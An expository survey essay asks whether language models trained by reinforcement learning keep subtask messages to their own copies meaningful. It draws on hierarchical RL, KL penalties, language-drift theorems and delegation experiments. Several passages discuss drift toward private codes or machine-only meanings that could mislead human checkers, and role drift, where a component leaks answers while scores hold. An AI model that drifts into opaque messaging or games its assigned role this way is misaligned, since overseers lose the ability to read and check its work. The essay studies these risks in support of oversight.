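# Do pretrained language models keep learned delegation meaningful under reinforcement learning?

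## The argument and the terms it needs

A language model delegates when it writes a subtask, hands it to another model instance, and uses the answer. For some years, engineers mostly made this possible by wrapping a finished model in a program that let it call copies of itself. Researchers now also train models to delegate through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Nobody has settled whether subtasks written under that training keep meaning what they appear to mean, though there is an optimistic argument that they can.

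A question from DeepDive, a collection of research puzzles, illustrates delegation. It describes an unnamed historic state in Southeast Asia whose last ruler lost it to European conquest early in the sixteenth century. A legend that later became a film connects this ruler with a woman on a mountain who set conditions for marriage. The task is to find the year the film came out, which is 1962. One model could do all the searching itself, or it could write three subtasks for fresh copies of itself, one to identify the state and its ruler, one to find the legend, and one to find the film and its date. Each copy starts with an empty context window (the text a model can take in at once), does its own searching and sends back a line or two. The original model never sees the pages its copies read.

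Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a small model to delegate in this way. It answered 40% of 50 held-out DeepDive questions correctly, against 24% for the same model trained to work alone. Its DeepDive subtasks ran almost entirely in sequence, since the legend is hard to look up before the ruler has been found. Only 1.6% of its delegations there ran at the same time, compared with 83.9% in a crafting game whose parts are largely independent.

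The instance that writes subtasks is the orchestrator, and an instance that carries one out is a worker. The text the orchestrator sends to a worker is the subtask message. A worker may also act as orchestrator to workers of its own. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) uses a simple setup in which the model has two tools, one that reads a slice of a document and one that spawns a "fresh-context copy of yourself" to solve whatever subtask the model writes. Apart from some general instructions, the copy receives only the subtask message.

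Commercial systems already delegate this way. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a research product in which a lead agent analyses a query and spawns several subagents to research different parts of it. Developers differ over whether to train only the orchestrator or the workers as well. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), the team behind the Kimi models trains the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and freezes the workers. The method in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead updates a single policy that serves as both, as Gandhi and colleagues also do. If the workers are frozen, an orchestrator that drifts into private shorthand should lose reward, because the workers still read words in the old sense. If the orchestrator and workers learn together, that penalty is gone, and both can drift towards the same new meanings.

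Readable subtasks let people check work piece by piece. Someone who reads the three messages about the film and the three replies can see at which step an answer went wrong. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) add in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* that if the subtasks are really separate pieces of the work, a developer can also run them in parallel or give them to cheaper models.

### Policies, rewards and hierarchies

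Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of mostly human text. This produces a policy, which in reinforcement learning means the probability distribution from which an agent draws its actions. A language model's actions are tokens. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. It writes a subtask message the same way it writes an answer.

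Reinforcement learning then changes the policy using a reward, a number assigned to each attempt. In a simple version, the model attempts the same question several times. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the average of the others, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable. Outcome-only reinforcement learning scores only the final result, not the steps or messages that led to it. For a question with a checkable answer, the reward is typically 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise.

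In the film example, an attempt that ends in "1962" gets a reward of 1, which reinforces every token in it equally, including those in the three subtask messages. If the message about the legend was garbled and the worker found the right story by luck, training would still reinforce the garbled message. Gandhi and colleagues instead score each instance in the tree on its own assigned task, using another language model as judge where no exact check exists. Outcome-only training is simpler because it doesn't require judging the intermediate steps, and most worries about whether delegation stays meaningful are about this kind of training.

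The idea of learning to split a task is much older than language models. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses subgoals or skills and a low-level policy carries them out. The standard unit is the option, a skill made up of a low-level policy and rules for when it may start and when it stops. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) describe a robot whose behaviour a person can follow as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", but could not understand from the forces at its joints. They note that people can also give corrective feedback at the level of these skills. But a person would supply those names. An agent that discovers its own skills often labels them with only a number or a vector, and the label means whatever the low-level policy happens to do on receiving it.

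### KL divergence and the KL penalty

The argument relies on a way to hold a model near its starting point, and for that one needs a measure of distance between policies. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Suppose that at some point in a task the model can either delegate or search for itself. Before reinforcement learning it does each half the time (this is Q). Afterwards it delegates 90% of the time (this is P). Then

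KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Otherwise the order matters, because the average runs over whichever distribution comes first. Averaging over Q instead gives KL(Q ‖ P) ≈ 0.51. If the model comes to delegate 99.9% of the time, KL(P ‖ Q) rises only to 0.69, while KL(Q ‖ P) reaches 2.76. As the model searches for itself ever more rarely, KL(P ‖ Q) never passes ln 2, about 0.693, but KL(Q ‖ P) grows without limit. Training can therefore nearly eliminate something the starting model did half the time while KL(P ‖ Q) stays modest.

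A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the trained model's KL divergence from a reference model, the frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The standard form puts the trained model first, as in KL(P ‖ Q) above. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training code estimates the penalty token by token, as a coefficient β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token actually written. With β at 0.1, a token to which the trained model gives probability 0.9 and the reference model 0.5 reduces the reward by about 0.06. The textbook justifies the penalty for cases where the reward comes from a second model trained to imitate human judgements, because the policy may exploit that model's errors and the penalty limits how far it can do so. An exact check on the final answer has no such imitation errors,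 so keeping the penalty there needs another reason, such as preserving the meaning of subtask messages.

### Four steps

With those terms the optimistic argument is short.

1. Reward alone does not fix what a learned subgoal means.
2. A pretrained model starts with subtask descriptions that already mean something, both to the instance that writes them and to the instance that reads them.
3. A KL penalty to the starting model can preserve that meaning during training.
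4. So learned delegation by language models can stay readable where classical hierarchies did not.

The pieces come from different people, and none of them asserts the whole.

Reward does not determine which skill a label refers to. Suppose an agent has learned two skills, numbered 1 for opening doors and 2 for climbing stairs. If we swap the numbers in both the policy that chooses skills and the policy that acts, the agent behaves exactly as before and earns the same reward. Reward also does not guarantee that the agent will keep two skills worth naming. Classical hierarchies are prone to collapse, the loss of a learned hierarchy's structure, as when one skill does the whole task or every skill lasts one step.

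Pretraining seems to supply what learned delegation was missing, because an instruction like "find the film's release year" does not get its meaning from the reward. Gandhi and colleagues contrast their approach with classical hierarchical reinforcement learning. Their subtasks are in natural language, and the same policy writes them and carries them out, whereas the older methods use fixed action abstractions or separate high- and low-level policies. Klissarov and colleagues observe more generally that skills from large language models will usually be easier to interpret, since the models rest on human priors and work through natural language. The older vocabulary still applies to language models. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, defines a subgoal as a "textual intermediate objective" that normally takes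 several actions to complete.

The starting model's prior over meaning is what it already takes words and instructions to mean. Its prior over strategy is how likely it is to split a task in a useful way. A model may have a good prior of one kind and a poor prior of the other. Sandlund found that several capable models, before any training with his two tools, delegated only occasionally and sometimes passed the whole original question to a subagent. Those messages were clear but unhelpful. The second premise concerns only the prior over meaning, but a KL penalty holds the model to both priors, so a penalty strong enough to preserve what words mean may also preserve the bad delegation habits that training was supposed to correct.

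The idea that a penalty can preserve what pretraining supplied owes most to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They showed that maximising reward without a penalty drives a language model towards a degenerate policy that produces only the highest-scoring text. They argued that training with the penalty amounts to Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence, so a text to which the starting model assigns very low probability needs a great deal of reward before it becomes common. They were concerned with the fluency and diversity of a single model's output. Extending their argument to the meaning of messages between model instances is a substantial step, because the penalty acts on the probabilities of tokens and not on how a worker interprets them.

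Current practice also differs somewhat from the extension. *Recursive Agent Optimization* optimizes rewards alone, with no KL term. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) includes a penalty towards the fixed initial model, with a weight of 0.1, and a loss for imitating that model's answers to general prompts. But the penalty applies only to tokens whose advantage is exactly zero, so it does not constrain the tokens whose probabilities the reward directly changes.

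### The counterclaim

The opposing claim is that heavy reinforcement learning erodes the starting point anyway. The best-known version of this claim concerns the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give arguments for both sides in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and safety institutes. They hold that pretraining leaves a strong "natural language prior", so models tend to use their written reasoning much as people use language. That is close to the second premise. They also warn that the prior may not last, because training has changed. Under earlier training recipes, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or rated, whereas outcome-only training rewards a correct answer however the model arrives at it. As developers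 scale up outcome-only training, it may no longer favour legible reasoning.

A subtask message similarly lies between the question and the scored answer, and under outcome-only training it matters only through its effect on that answer. It differs in having a second reader, the worker, which must be able to use it. This gives its meaning some protection, but only to the extent that the worker keeps interpreting messages the same way.

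The danger is language drift, in which a model's wording, or what its words mean, moves away from ordinary human usage during training. Sullivan and Koller (2026) state the counterclaim most sharply in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They prove that training on final-answer reward alone sets no upper limit on drift, while supervised training on a fixed set of examples does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. If that is right, a developer cannot have both the full benefit of training and a fixed guarantee of readable language.

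Neither theorem shows that the third premise is false. The theorem that drift has no limit shows what the reward permits, but a model may still stay close to ordinary English because nothing pushes it away. That theorem also covers training without a KL penalty, which the optimist proposes to add. The trade-off between drift and reward does apply to the optimist's case, but Sullivan and Koller leave open how steep it is, and for many tasks the lost reward may be trivial. They also define drift as a KL divergence with human language first and the model second, the reverse of the order in the penalty. In the example above, their measure rose to 2.76 while the penalised one stayed below 0.70. A model could therefore keep the penalty small throughout training and still drift a long way by their definition.

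Plain wording would not show that delegation is still meaningful either. Role drift occurs when a component of a trained system stops doing its assigned job while the system's final accuracy holds or rises. Cao and colleagues found it in a model trained to break questions into parts for a weaker model to answer. The model began putting the answer in the sub-questions. Such a sub-question can be clear, correct English even though the weaker model no longer has to work out the answer.

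## Why hierarchies learned from reward alone lose their structure

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that reward alone does not determine what a learned subgoal means. Classical hierarchical reinforcement learning is the natural place to test this, because researchers there have spent years training hierarchies on little besides reward. Those hierarchies fail in two ways. Some collapse, leaving no subgoals to interpret. Others keep their structure and score well, but their subgoals mean nothing to a person. These failures have different causes, and pretraining affects them differently.

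### How option-critic learns a hierarchy

Early methods for learning options mostly looked for useful states, such as doorways, and then trained a policy to reach each one. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) instead introduced a method that learns all its parts together. The designer specifies only the number of options. Each option has its own low-level policy and its own stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state. When an option ends, a chooser picks the next one. A critic estimates how much future reward each option will bring from each state.

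The standard test is Four Rooms, a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise.

1. The chooser picks an option, usually the one the critic rates highest and occasionally a random one.
2. The option's policy makes a move, and the environment returns a new state and a reward.
3. The critic adjusts its estimate in the light of that reward.
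4. The option's policy shifts towards moves with high estimated value.
5. The stopping rule changes, using the critic's estimates for the new state.
6. The option ends or continues at random, according to its stopping probability. If it ends, the chooser picks again.

The task reward is the only outside signal. It reaches the stopping rule through the critic, in an update of this form:

change in stopping probability ∝ −( Q(s, o) − V(s) )

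Here Q(s, o) is the estimated value of continuing option o from state s, and V(s) is the estimated value of letting the chooser pick again. If continuing is worse than choosing again, the option becomes more likely to stop in that state.

This update to the stopping probability pushes almost entirely in one direction. When the chooser takes the highest-rated option, V(s) is the value of the best option available, so Q(s, o) − V(s) is zero for the best option and negative for every other. Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *When Do Options Help?* that the update can then raise a stopping probability but never lower it. Suppose the critic values option 1 at 0.80 in some square and option 2 at 0.82. Option 1 becomes more likely to stop there. If later estimates put option 1 ahead, option 2 becomes more likely to stop too, but option 1's earlier increase isn't reversed because its difference is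 now zero. This can happen even if the options are equally good. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) note in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the estimates is enough to trigger a stop.

An agent can behave optimally by choosing each move separately, so it never needs an option that lasts. Stopping an option loses no reward, since the agent can pick the same one again, whereas continuing with a slightly worse option loses some. Bacon and colleagues observed that optimising for reward tends to shorten options over time.

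### Collapse

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that without a correction, the average stopping probability on Atari games quickly reached 100%, so every option lasted one step. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) measured an average option duration of about 1.5 steps for the unmodified algorithm in Four Rooms.

A hierarchy can also collapse when one option grows until it covers the whole task. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, show a path on which a single option runs from start to finish, and observe that this leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, just as one-step options do. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, explain that the agent mostly runs the option that currently looks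 best, so that option gets most of the practice and the others never improve enough to displace it. They also describe a case in which several options survive but become nearly identical.

Correcting the first kind of collapse can cause the second. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the difference in the stopping update, so the update makes an option less likely to stop when its value is within 0.01 of the best. If all the options have similar values, as they may in a task with small rewards, this margin can keep whichever option started first running indefinitely.

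### What the extra options contribute

Option-critic agents in Four Rooms still do better as they get more options. In September 2026, Liu and Jing tested whether this improvement is evidence that the hierarchy works. They trained agents with 1, 2, 4 and 8 options for 1,000 episodes, with 350 random seeds for each condition, on five versions of the maze that differed in how often a move went astray. They then froze each agent, switched off random moves within options, and calculated the exact average number of steps it would need to reach the goal, with a limit of 1,000.

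One experiment forced every option to stop after every step, so an option was only a number that the agent redrew before each move. If lasting skills produced the gain from extra options, the gain should have vanished, but the table shows that it didn't. The first pair of columns comes from agents that received a penalty of 1 per move, and the second pair from agents that earned a reward only at the goal.

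| Options | Learned stopping | Forced stopping at every step | No random moves within options | Random moves restored midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 | 56 | 60 |

*Average steps to the goal in Liu and Jing; lower is better.*

The differences between learned and forced stopping are within the noise at every number of options. A second comparison measured performance late in training, with a reward only at the goal. In that comparison, learned stopping took 12% to 24% fewer steps with two options, about the same number with four, and 11% to 37% more with eight.

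Liu and Jing also prove that such a rule does not reliably help. If the chooser and the stopping rule use the same estimates, and the chooser takes the highest, the update aims for a rule that stops the option at every step, which adds nothing. If the chooser explores and the stopping rule does not, the rule can block the exploration. In their example, one option gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and the other always gives 0.5. With probability one in sixteen, the first two tries of the better option both give 0. The chooser adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried, so it eventually proposes the better one again. But the stopping rule compares the plain averages, 0.5 against 0, and keeps the worse option running forever. They also give a case where the same blocking saves the agent from pointless exploration.

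The fault lay in the options' own policies. In the original settings, each policy reacts so strongly to early estimates that one slightly favourable result can push the probability of a move from 25% to above 99%. The option then almost never tries another move in that state, so it never corrects a mistaken choice. Liu and Jing call an option necrotic in a state when it has settled on a move that no optimal policy would make.

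To check this, they trained agents for 500 episodes, copied each one, and had the copy make random moves 10% of the time within its options for the rest of training. The last two columns of the table compare the originals with the copies. With a single option, the random moves cut the number of steps from 307 to 55, and all 350 seeds improved. With eight options, they slightly worsened performance. A single option with enough exploration did as well as eight without it.

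Extra options had been masking the fault. In the most disruptive version of the maze, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. The chance that all of them were necrotic in the same state fell from 59% with one option to 37% with two, 16% with four and 4% with eight. If the options had failed independently, it would have been 1.5% with eight. Having eight options helped because they were often necrotic in different states, but the chooser still picked a necrotic option in 43% of states where a sound one was available.

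The study's tests of necrosis need a maze small enough to solve exactly. In versions with neural networks and continuous movement, the learned stopping rule had no consistent effect. The result about exploration did carry over to these versions, where one option without exploration ran close to the 1,000-step limit and two different ways of adding exploration reduced this to between 156 and 299 steps. The study did not test the corrected stopping rules described below.

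Outside mazes too, a hierarchy can improve with size without dividing the work in any useful way. An orchestrator that sends three workers the same unclear subtask may beat one that works alone, because the workers make different mistakes. So a higher score from delegation is weak evidence that the subtasks mean what they appear to mean.

### Why the labels stay arbitrary

Even if an agent avoids these problems and learns eight distinct options that last a sensible time, reward doesn't determine what each option's number means.

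The high-level policy (the manager) sends the low-level policy (the worker) one of eight numbers, called codes. Reordering the codes in the same way in both policies leaves the reward unchanged, as swapping the door and stair skills did earlier. Eight codes can be ordered in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 ways, each giving an equivalent hierarchy. If someone scrambles the manager's codes after training and lets the worker relearn them, reward falls at first but can then return to its old level, with every code meaning something new.

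This is less of a problem if each code stands for a behaviour that a person could describe. An observer could watch the agent, write down what each of the eight codes means, and read its plans from then on. Bacon and colleagues found a case like this in the Atari game Seaquest, where an agent with two options used one mainly for moving up and the other mainly for moving down. In Four Rooms, their options tended to stop near doorways, where a human designer might have put the subgoals.

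An agent that switches options at a doorway and one that switches three squares later can walk the same path and earn the same reward. Only the first agent's option has a natural name, "go to the door", but training on reward does not favor it over the other.

Collapse makes the dictionary much harder to write. If every option lasts one step, the codes can be permuted separately in every square without changing the agent's behaviour, so code 3 can mean "up" in one square and "left" in the next. The dictionary would then have to be as long as the policy. Preventing collapse restores some consistency, because an option that runs across many squares has to keep the same code throughout, but it doesn't give the codes a human meaning.

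### What the added terms constrained

Researchers responded to collapse by adding terms to the training objective. The best known is the deliberation cost of Harb and colleagues, a fixed penalty η applied whenever an option stops. In the stopping update, η is added to the difference Q(s, o) − V(s). With the earlier values of Q = 0.80 and V = 0.82, the difference is −0.02 and the option becomes more likely to stop. A penalty of 0.03 raises this to +0.01, and the option becomes less likely to stop. Harb and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that choosing an option takes computation, so an agent with limited computation should choose less often.

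The charge partly worked. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, options lasted a long time and ended mainly at intersections. But the right charge depends on the size of a game's rewards, and scores were erratic. In one version of the method, the final score on the game Asterix was 1,950 with no charge, 700 with a charge of 0.010, 8,700 with 0.025 and 2,450 with 0.030.

Ammoura and colleagues show that training cannot usefully set the penalty for switching options by maximising reward, because the best penalty is then zero. Instead, they base it on how far the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative. In Four Rooms, this produced options of about 3 steps and paths of 19 steps, compared with paths of 27 for plain option-critic. A rival method, which bases the penalty on how long an option has lasted, produced options of 27 steps but much worse paths of 69, so longer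 options are not necessarily better. They add that their results are not evidence that the options have specialised in meaning.

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained the stopping rule without reward, teaching each option to end in as few different states as possible so that its outcome is predictable. This gives each option something like a destination, but any single final state satisfies the objective equally well, and in practice the algorithm tended to settle on states the agent visited often.

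Diversity rewards are meant to keep options from becoming copies of each other and to keep one option from taking over. Kamat and Precup give the agent a bonus when its options would act differently in the same state, and train options to stop where they differ more than usual. In simulated robot control with two options, the agent kept using both, while plain option-critic came to rely on one. Another method, DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), trains a second network to predict from the current state which skill is running. As Klissarov and colleagues describe it, the reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability the network gives to the true skill z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. The reward is higher when skills lead to recognisably different states.

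Each term rules out some form of collapse, but none rules out relabelling. Renumbering the options changes neither the deliberation cost nor how predictable their endings are. If DIAYN picks its skills with equal probability, renumbering them and relabelling the guessing network's outputs to match also leaves its reward unchanged. The guessing network can therefore distinguish skill 3 from skill 5 perfectly even if nobody knows what either skill is for.

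### Where pretraining could help

A pretrained model could help with the problem of arbitrary labels, because its labels are sentences that it already responds to in particular ways. Freezing the worker keeps those responses fixed. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) does this with a low-level agent trained on human instructions, so that the two levels cannot develop a private code.

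If the orchestrator and workers train together, a scrambled vocabulary could in principle earn as much reward as English once both had learned it. But they would start from English, and would have to go through a period of misunderstanding to switch. A KL penalty also discourages the switch, because a scrambled vocabulary is far from the reference model and earns no extra reward. Even a weak penalty is then enough to favor English. If a private code earns more than English, however, for instance by packing more into a short message, the penalty has to outweigh that gain.

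Collapse happens because a reward for the final result gives an agent no reason to keep a division of labour it can do without, and knowing what instructions mean doesn't change that. A model can understand every possible subtask message and still do the whole task itself. It can also hand the whole question to a single worker, as some of the models Sandlund tested did before any training with his tools. If pretraining protects against collapse, it does so through the prior over strategy, by supplying sensible habits of dividing work that training then has some reason to keep.

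## What a subtask description means to a pretrained model

The second premise of the optimistic argument is that subtask descriptions mean something to a pretrained model before reinforcement learning begins. Testing this premise requires defining shared meaning.

Suppose an orchestrator sends a worker the subtask message "find the year the film came out". The orchestrator would accept a certain set of replies as carrying out the message, and the worker aims for a set of replies too. Call each set that instance's interpretation of the message. A pair of instances has a prior over meaning if, before they train together, their interpretations nearly coincide for the messages the orchestrator is likely to write. The interpretations have to match before joint training because any two policies trained together on a shared reward may come to agree on a code, and that agreement would not come from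 pretraining. For delegation to be readable, a person's interpretation has to match as well. Otherwise, the two instances could agree with each other and still mislead whoever checks their work.

A system can use words without relying on their meaning. Suppose an orchestrator picks from a menu of fifty sentences and has learned from reward which one works in which situation. The sentences then work as numbers would, and the relabelling argument applies to them. One can test for this with a sentence that neither instance met in training. If the agents learned each sentence only as a label, the new one will be useless to them, because only a meaning built from words carries over to new combinations.

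The prior over strategy is a separate matter, since a model that splits a task badly may still understand every instruction about the pieces.

### How earlier systems held meaning in place

Before large language models, researchers who wanted subgoals in words had to supply the meaning themselves. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) used a simulated scene with five objects that an agent could push around. A program could check whether any statement in a small, restricted form of English was true of the scene, for example that a red ball lay to the right of a purple one. The low-level policy received a reward when its action made the current instruction true. An untrained policy rarely did this, so the training program also relabeled each attempt with statements that had come true along the way, which turned a failed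 attempt at one instruction into a successful attempt at another.

The checking program was fixed and defined what every sentence meant, and the low-level policy learned to match it. To test whether the policy had learned more than to treat each sentence as an arbitrary label, the researchers left out of training every instruction with the word "red" in its first half, then tested on those instructions. A policy that read the sentences completed an average of 8.1 of them per episode, compared with 0.8 for a policy that received a code with the same information but no word structure, and 0.2 for random behaviour. The policy that read sentences completed 20.1 per episode on the instructions it had trained on, so it generalized only partly to the new combinations.

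The high-level policy then learned from the task reward which instruction to issue every five steps. It solved all three main arrangement tasks. A method without a hierarchy solved two, and neither option-critic nor HIRO, which uses target states as subgoals, learned a reasonable policy. Those methods could not learn from the checking program, which explains some of the gap.

But the high-level policy chose from a numbered list of 80 instructions, or 240 in a more varied scene, using one network output for each, and never read or wrote a sentence. It would have learned just as well if the list had been shuffled before training. The words had meaning for the low-level policy and for human observers, but the high-level policy used them only as labels. Its plans were readable because people had fixed the list and the checker in advance.

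*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* replaced the checker with human behaviour. Researchers at DeepMind paired people up, with one typing instructions and the other controlling a figure in a 3D world. The goal was to reach a golden apple behind a gate, and placing an object of the right colour on a sensor opened the gate. Hard versions included distracting objects. The low-level agent learned to imitate how the second person responded to each instruction, and the researchers then froze it. The high-level agent then learned which instructions to send, writing free text every eight steps. It trained on both the commands people had typed and the reward for reaching the apple.

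This hierarchical agent learned all four tasks, while an agent without a hierarchy learned only the easy ones from the same data. With reward alone or imitation alone, the hierarchical agent learned none of them in the time allowed. When the researchers weighted one signal a thousand times more heavily than the other, it managed the easy tasks but failed the hard ones.

In the run with reward alone, the frozen low-level agent understood instructions just as well, but this shared meaning was not enough for the high-level agent to find useful sentences by trial and error. When it had typed commands to learn from, they showed it which instructions people give in which situations. A pretrained language model also has this kind of knowledge, and the researchers proposed using one as the next step.

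### A learned code that did better than English

The systems described so far kept ordinary words because their designers required them to. *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary words are a burden because people can express one instruction in so many ways. Its method, TALAR, replaces English with a "task language" in which a string of binary digits indicates which relationships hold between which objects.

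The code came from training on English descriptions of changes in a scene, not from reward. One network took the scene before and after a change as input and produced a string of digits. The researchers hid some words in a description of the change and trained the network so that its digits helped predict them. BERT, an early pretrained language model, encoded the remaining words. A second network then learned to translate English instructions into the code, and a policy was trained with reinforcement learning to carry out the instructions.

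The researchers compared this policy with others that received the English more directly, varying the number of phrasings of each instruction.

| What the policy received | 1 phrasing | 5 phrasings | 9 phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task language | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| A separate slot for every sentence | 98.2% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| BERT encoding, continuous | 95.3% | 63.1% | 60.7% |
| BERT encoding, binary | 82.0% | 60.9% | 64.0% |

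*Success rate on the training instructions in Pang and colleagues.*

When each task had only one phrasing, the continuous BERT encoding came within five points of the task language, so most of English's disadvantage came from paraphrase. BERT had been pretrained on a great deal of text, but its encodings of sentences with the same meaning were scattered, so the policy had to learn by trial and error that "push the blue ball" and "can you push the blue ball" were the same task. Pretraining on text is therefore not enough to give a prior over meaning. Current language models handle paraphrases like these far better, so this disadvantage should mostly disappear for them.

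Pang and colleagues also tested the code inside a hierarchy, where two high-level policies had to arrange five balls to satisfy ten conditions. One policy issued instructions in the code, and the other used Jiang and colleagues' method. The one using the code learned noticeably faster. This suggests that reward can favour abandoning ordinary words, because a system free to choose its own subgoal language would have gained by adopting the code.

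However, the experiment compared a structured code with arbitrary numbers, not with English. Both versions used the same low-level policy, which had trained on the task language, and the rival high-level policy again chose from a numbered list. The researchers also built the code beforehand, so no agent abandoned English under pressure from reward. The experiment is evidence that a more convenient code can exist, but it leaves open whether reward would lead a model to one. The code was also less readable. Of the three parts the researchers examined, one tracked the blue ball, another tracked the purple ball, and they could not easily interpret the third.

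### One model as writer and reader

With a large language model, nobody has to write a checking program or collect commands for each new task. The orchestrator and the worker can start as copies of one model. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of agents that develop their own communication, uses the term symmetry when agents use words the same way whether they are sending or receiving. Without symmetry, a group may end up with separate codes for particular pairs and roles. A single pretrained model starts close to symmetry because the same parameters produce its words and interpret them. This holds for almost any sentence, whereas for Jiang and colleagues' low-level policy it held for a few hundred instructions and their paraphrases.

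But how a model interprets a description depends on its context as well as its parameters, and delegation removes context by design. If an orchestrator has just read about the legend of the woman on the mountain, its context identifies which film "the film" refers to, but a worker with a fresh context lacks that information.

The evidence suggests that an orchestrator has no special insight into how its own copy will react, which could otherwise make up for this. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine kinds of test, such as whether they caved to pushback or misused a tool, and asked the models to predict their own results. The predictions barely correlated with the behaviour (r = 0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. If this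 carries over to following instructions, which the tests did not cover, an orchestrator writes for its copy much as it would for any capable assistant. That is good for readability, because any meaning the two instances share then comes from common usage, which people also know.

A copy is still not an entirely neutral reader. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models that have gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, make more confident predictions after text they wrote themselves than after text from another model. This held even when both models had the same persona, such as a pirate.

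Models can also share meanings that people don't. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added one new word to Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only that word's internal representation until using it produced single-sentence answers. They then asked the model for synonyms, and one it suggested was "lack". When they asked an unmodified Gemma to "give me a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, a larger Google model, had not been trained on the invented word, but the same request cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Both models took "lack" to mean something like "brief", which no ordinary reader would. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. By the definition above, writer and reader agree on "lack" before any joint training, but a person checking the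 message would misread it.

Such words seem to be rare, and the researchers found this one only by searching. But some private meanings are already in the starting model, so reinforcement learning would not have to invent all of them.

### Vague subtasks

Missing details in a message are a harder test of a pretrained model's prior than odd wording is. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes a lead agent that gave its subagents too little detail. One investigated the 2021 semiconductor shortage, while two others ran nearly identical searches on 2025 supply chains. Each had interpreted its instructions reasonably. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, lists roles like "help me think" and "check this" among the common failures of delegation.

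Language models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 requirements a developer might have for three tasks, then wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply only in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

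These guesses were also unstable. Models' performance varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt on unstated requirements as on stated ones. After a model update, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. With the same prompts, one update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

Reinforcement learning also updates the model. An orchestrator could go on writing "summarise the findings" in ordinary English while what the worker produces as a summary changes, because the instruction leaves part of its meaning for the worker to fill in. Spelling out every requirement only partly fixes this, since Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19% as they added more requirements to one prompt.

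### Clear subtasks that are no use

A precise message can also send the worker after the wrong thing. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) used the same model as orchestrator and worker, in separate contexts, to look up simple facts such as the release years of books. One question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez that came out after GPT-5's training ended. As orchestrator, GPT-5 asked its worker for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker replied 2015, which is correct for the song.

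The writer and the reader interpreted that message identically, so the prior over meaning worked. The error arose before the message was written. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it usually added whether the title was a book, a film or something else. This addition was right 93% of the time for older books, but only 6% of the time for books published after its training data ended.

Averaged across four models, a single agent and a system that delegated every lookup both reached 77% accuracy on older facts. On newer facts, the single agent reached 75% and the delegating system 66%. The delegating system did worse partly because of wrong assumptions and partly because workers failed to report web pages they could not open.

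A person who compared the question with the message about the song would see the mistake at once, which is the benefit readable subtasks are supposed to bring. The worker could not catch it because it never saw the question. In another case, the orchestrator asked for a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The worker came across the novel three times in its search results and still guessed 1913.

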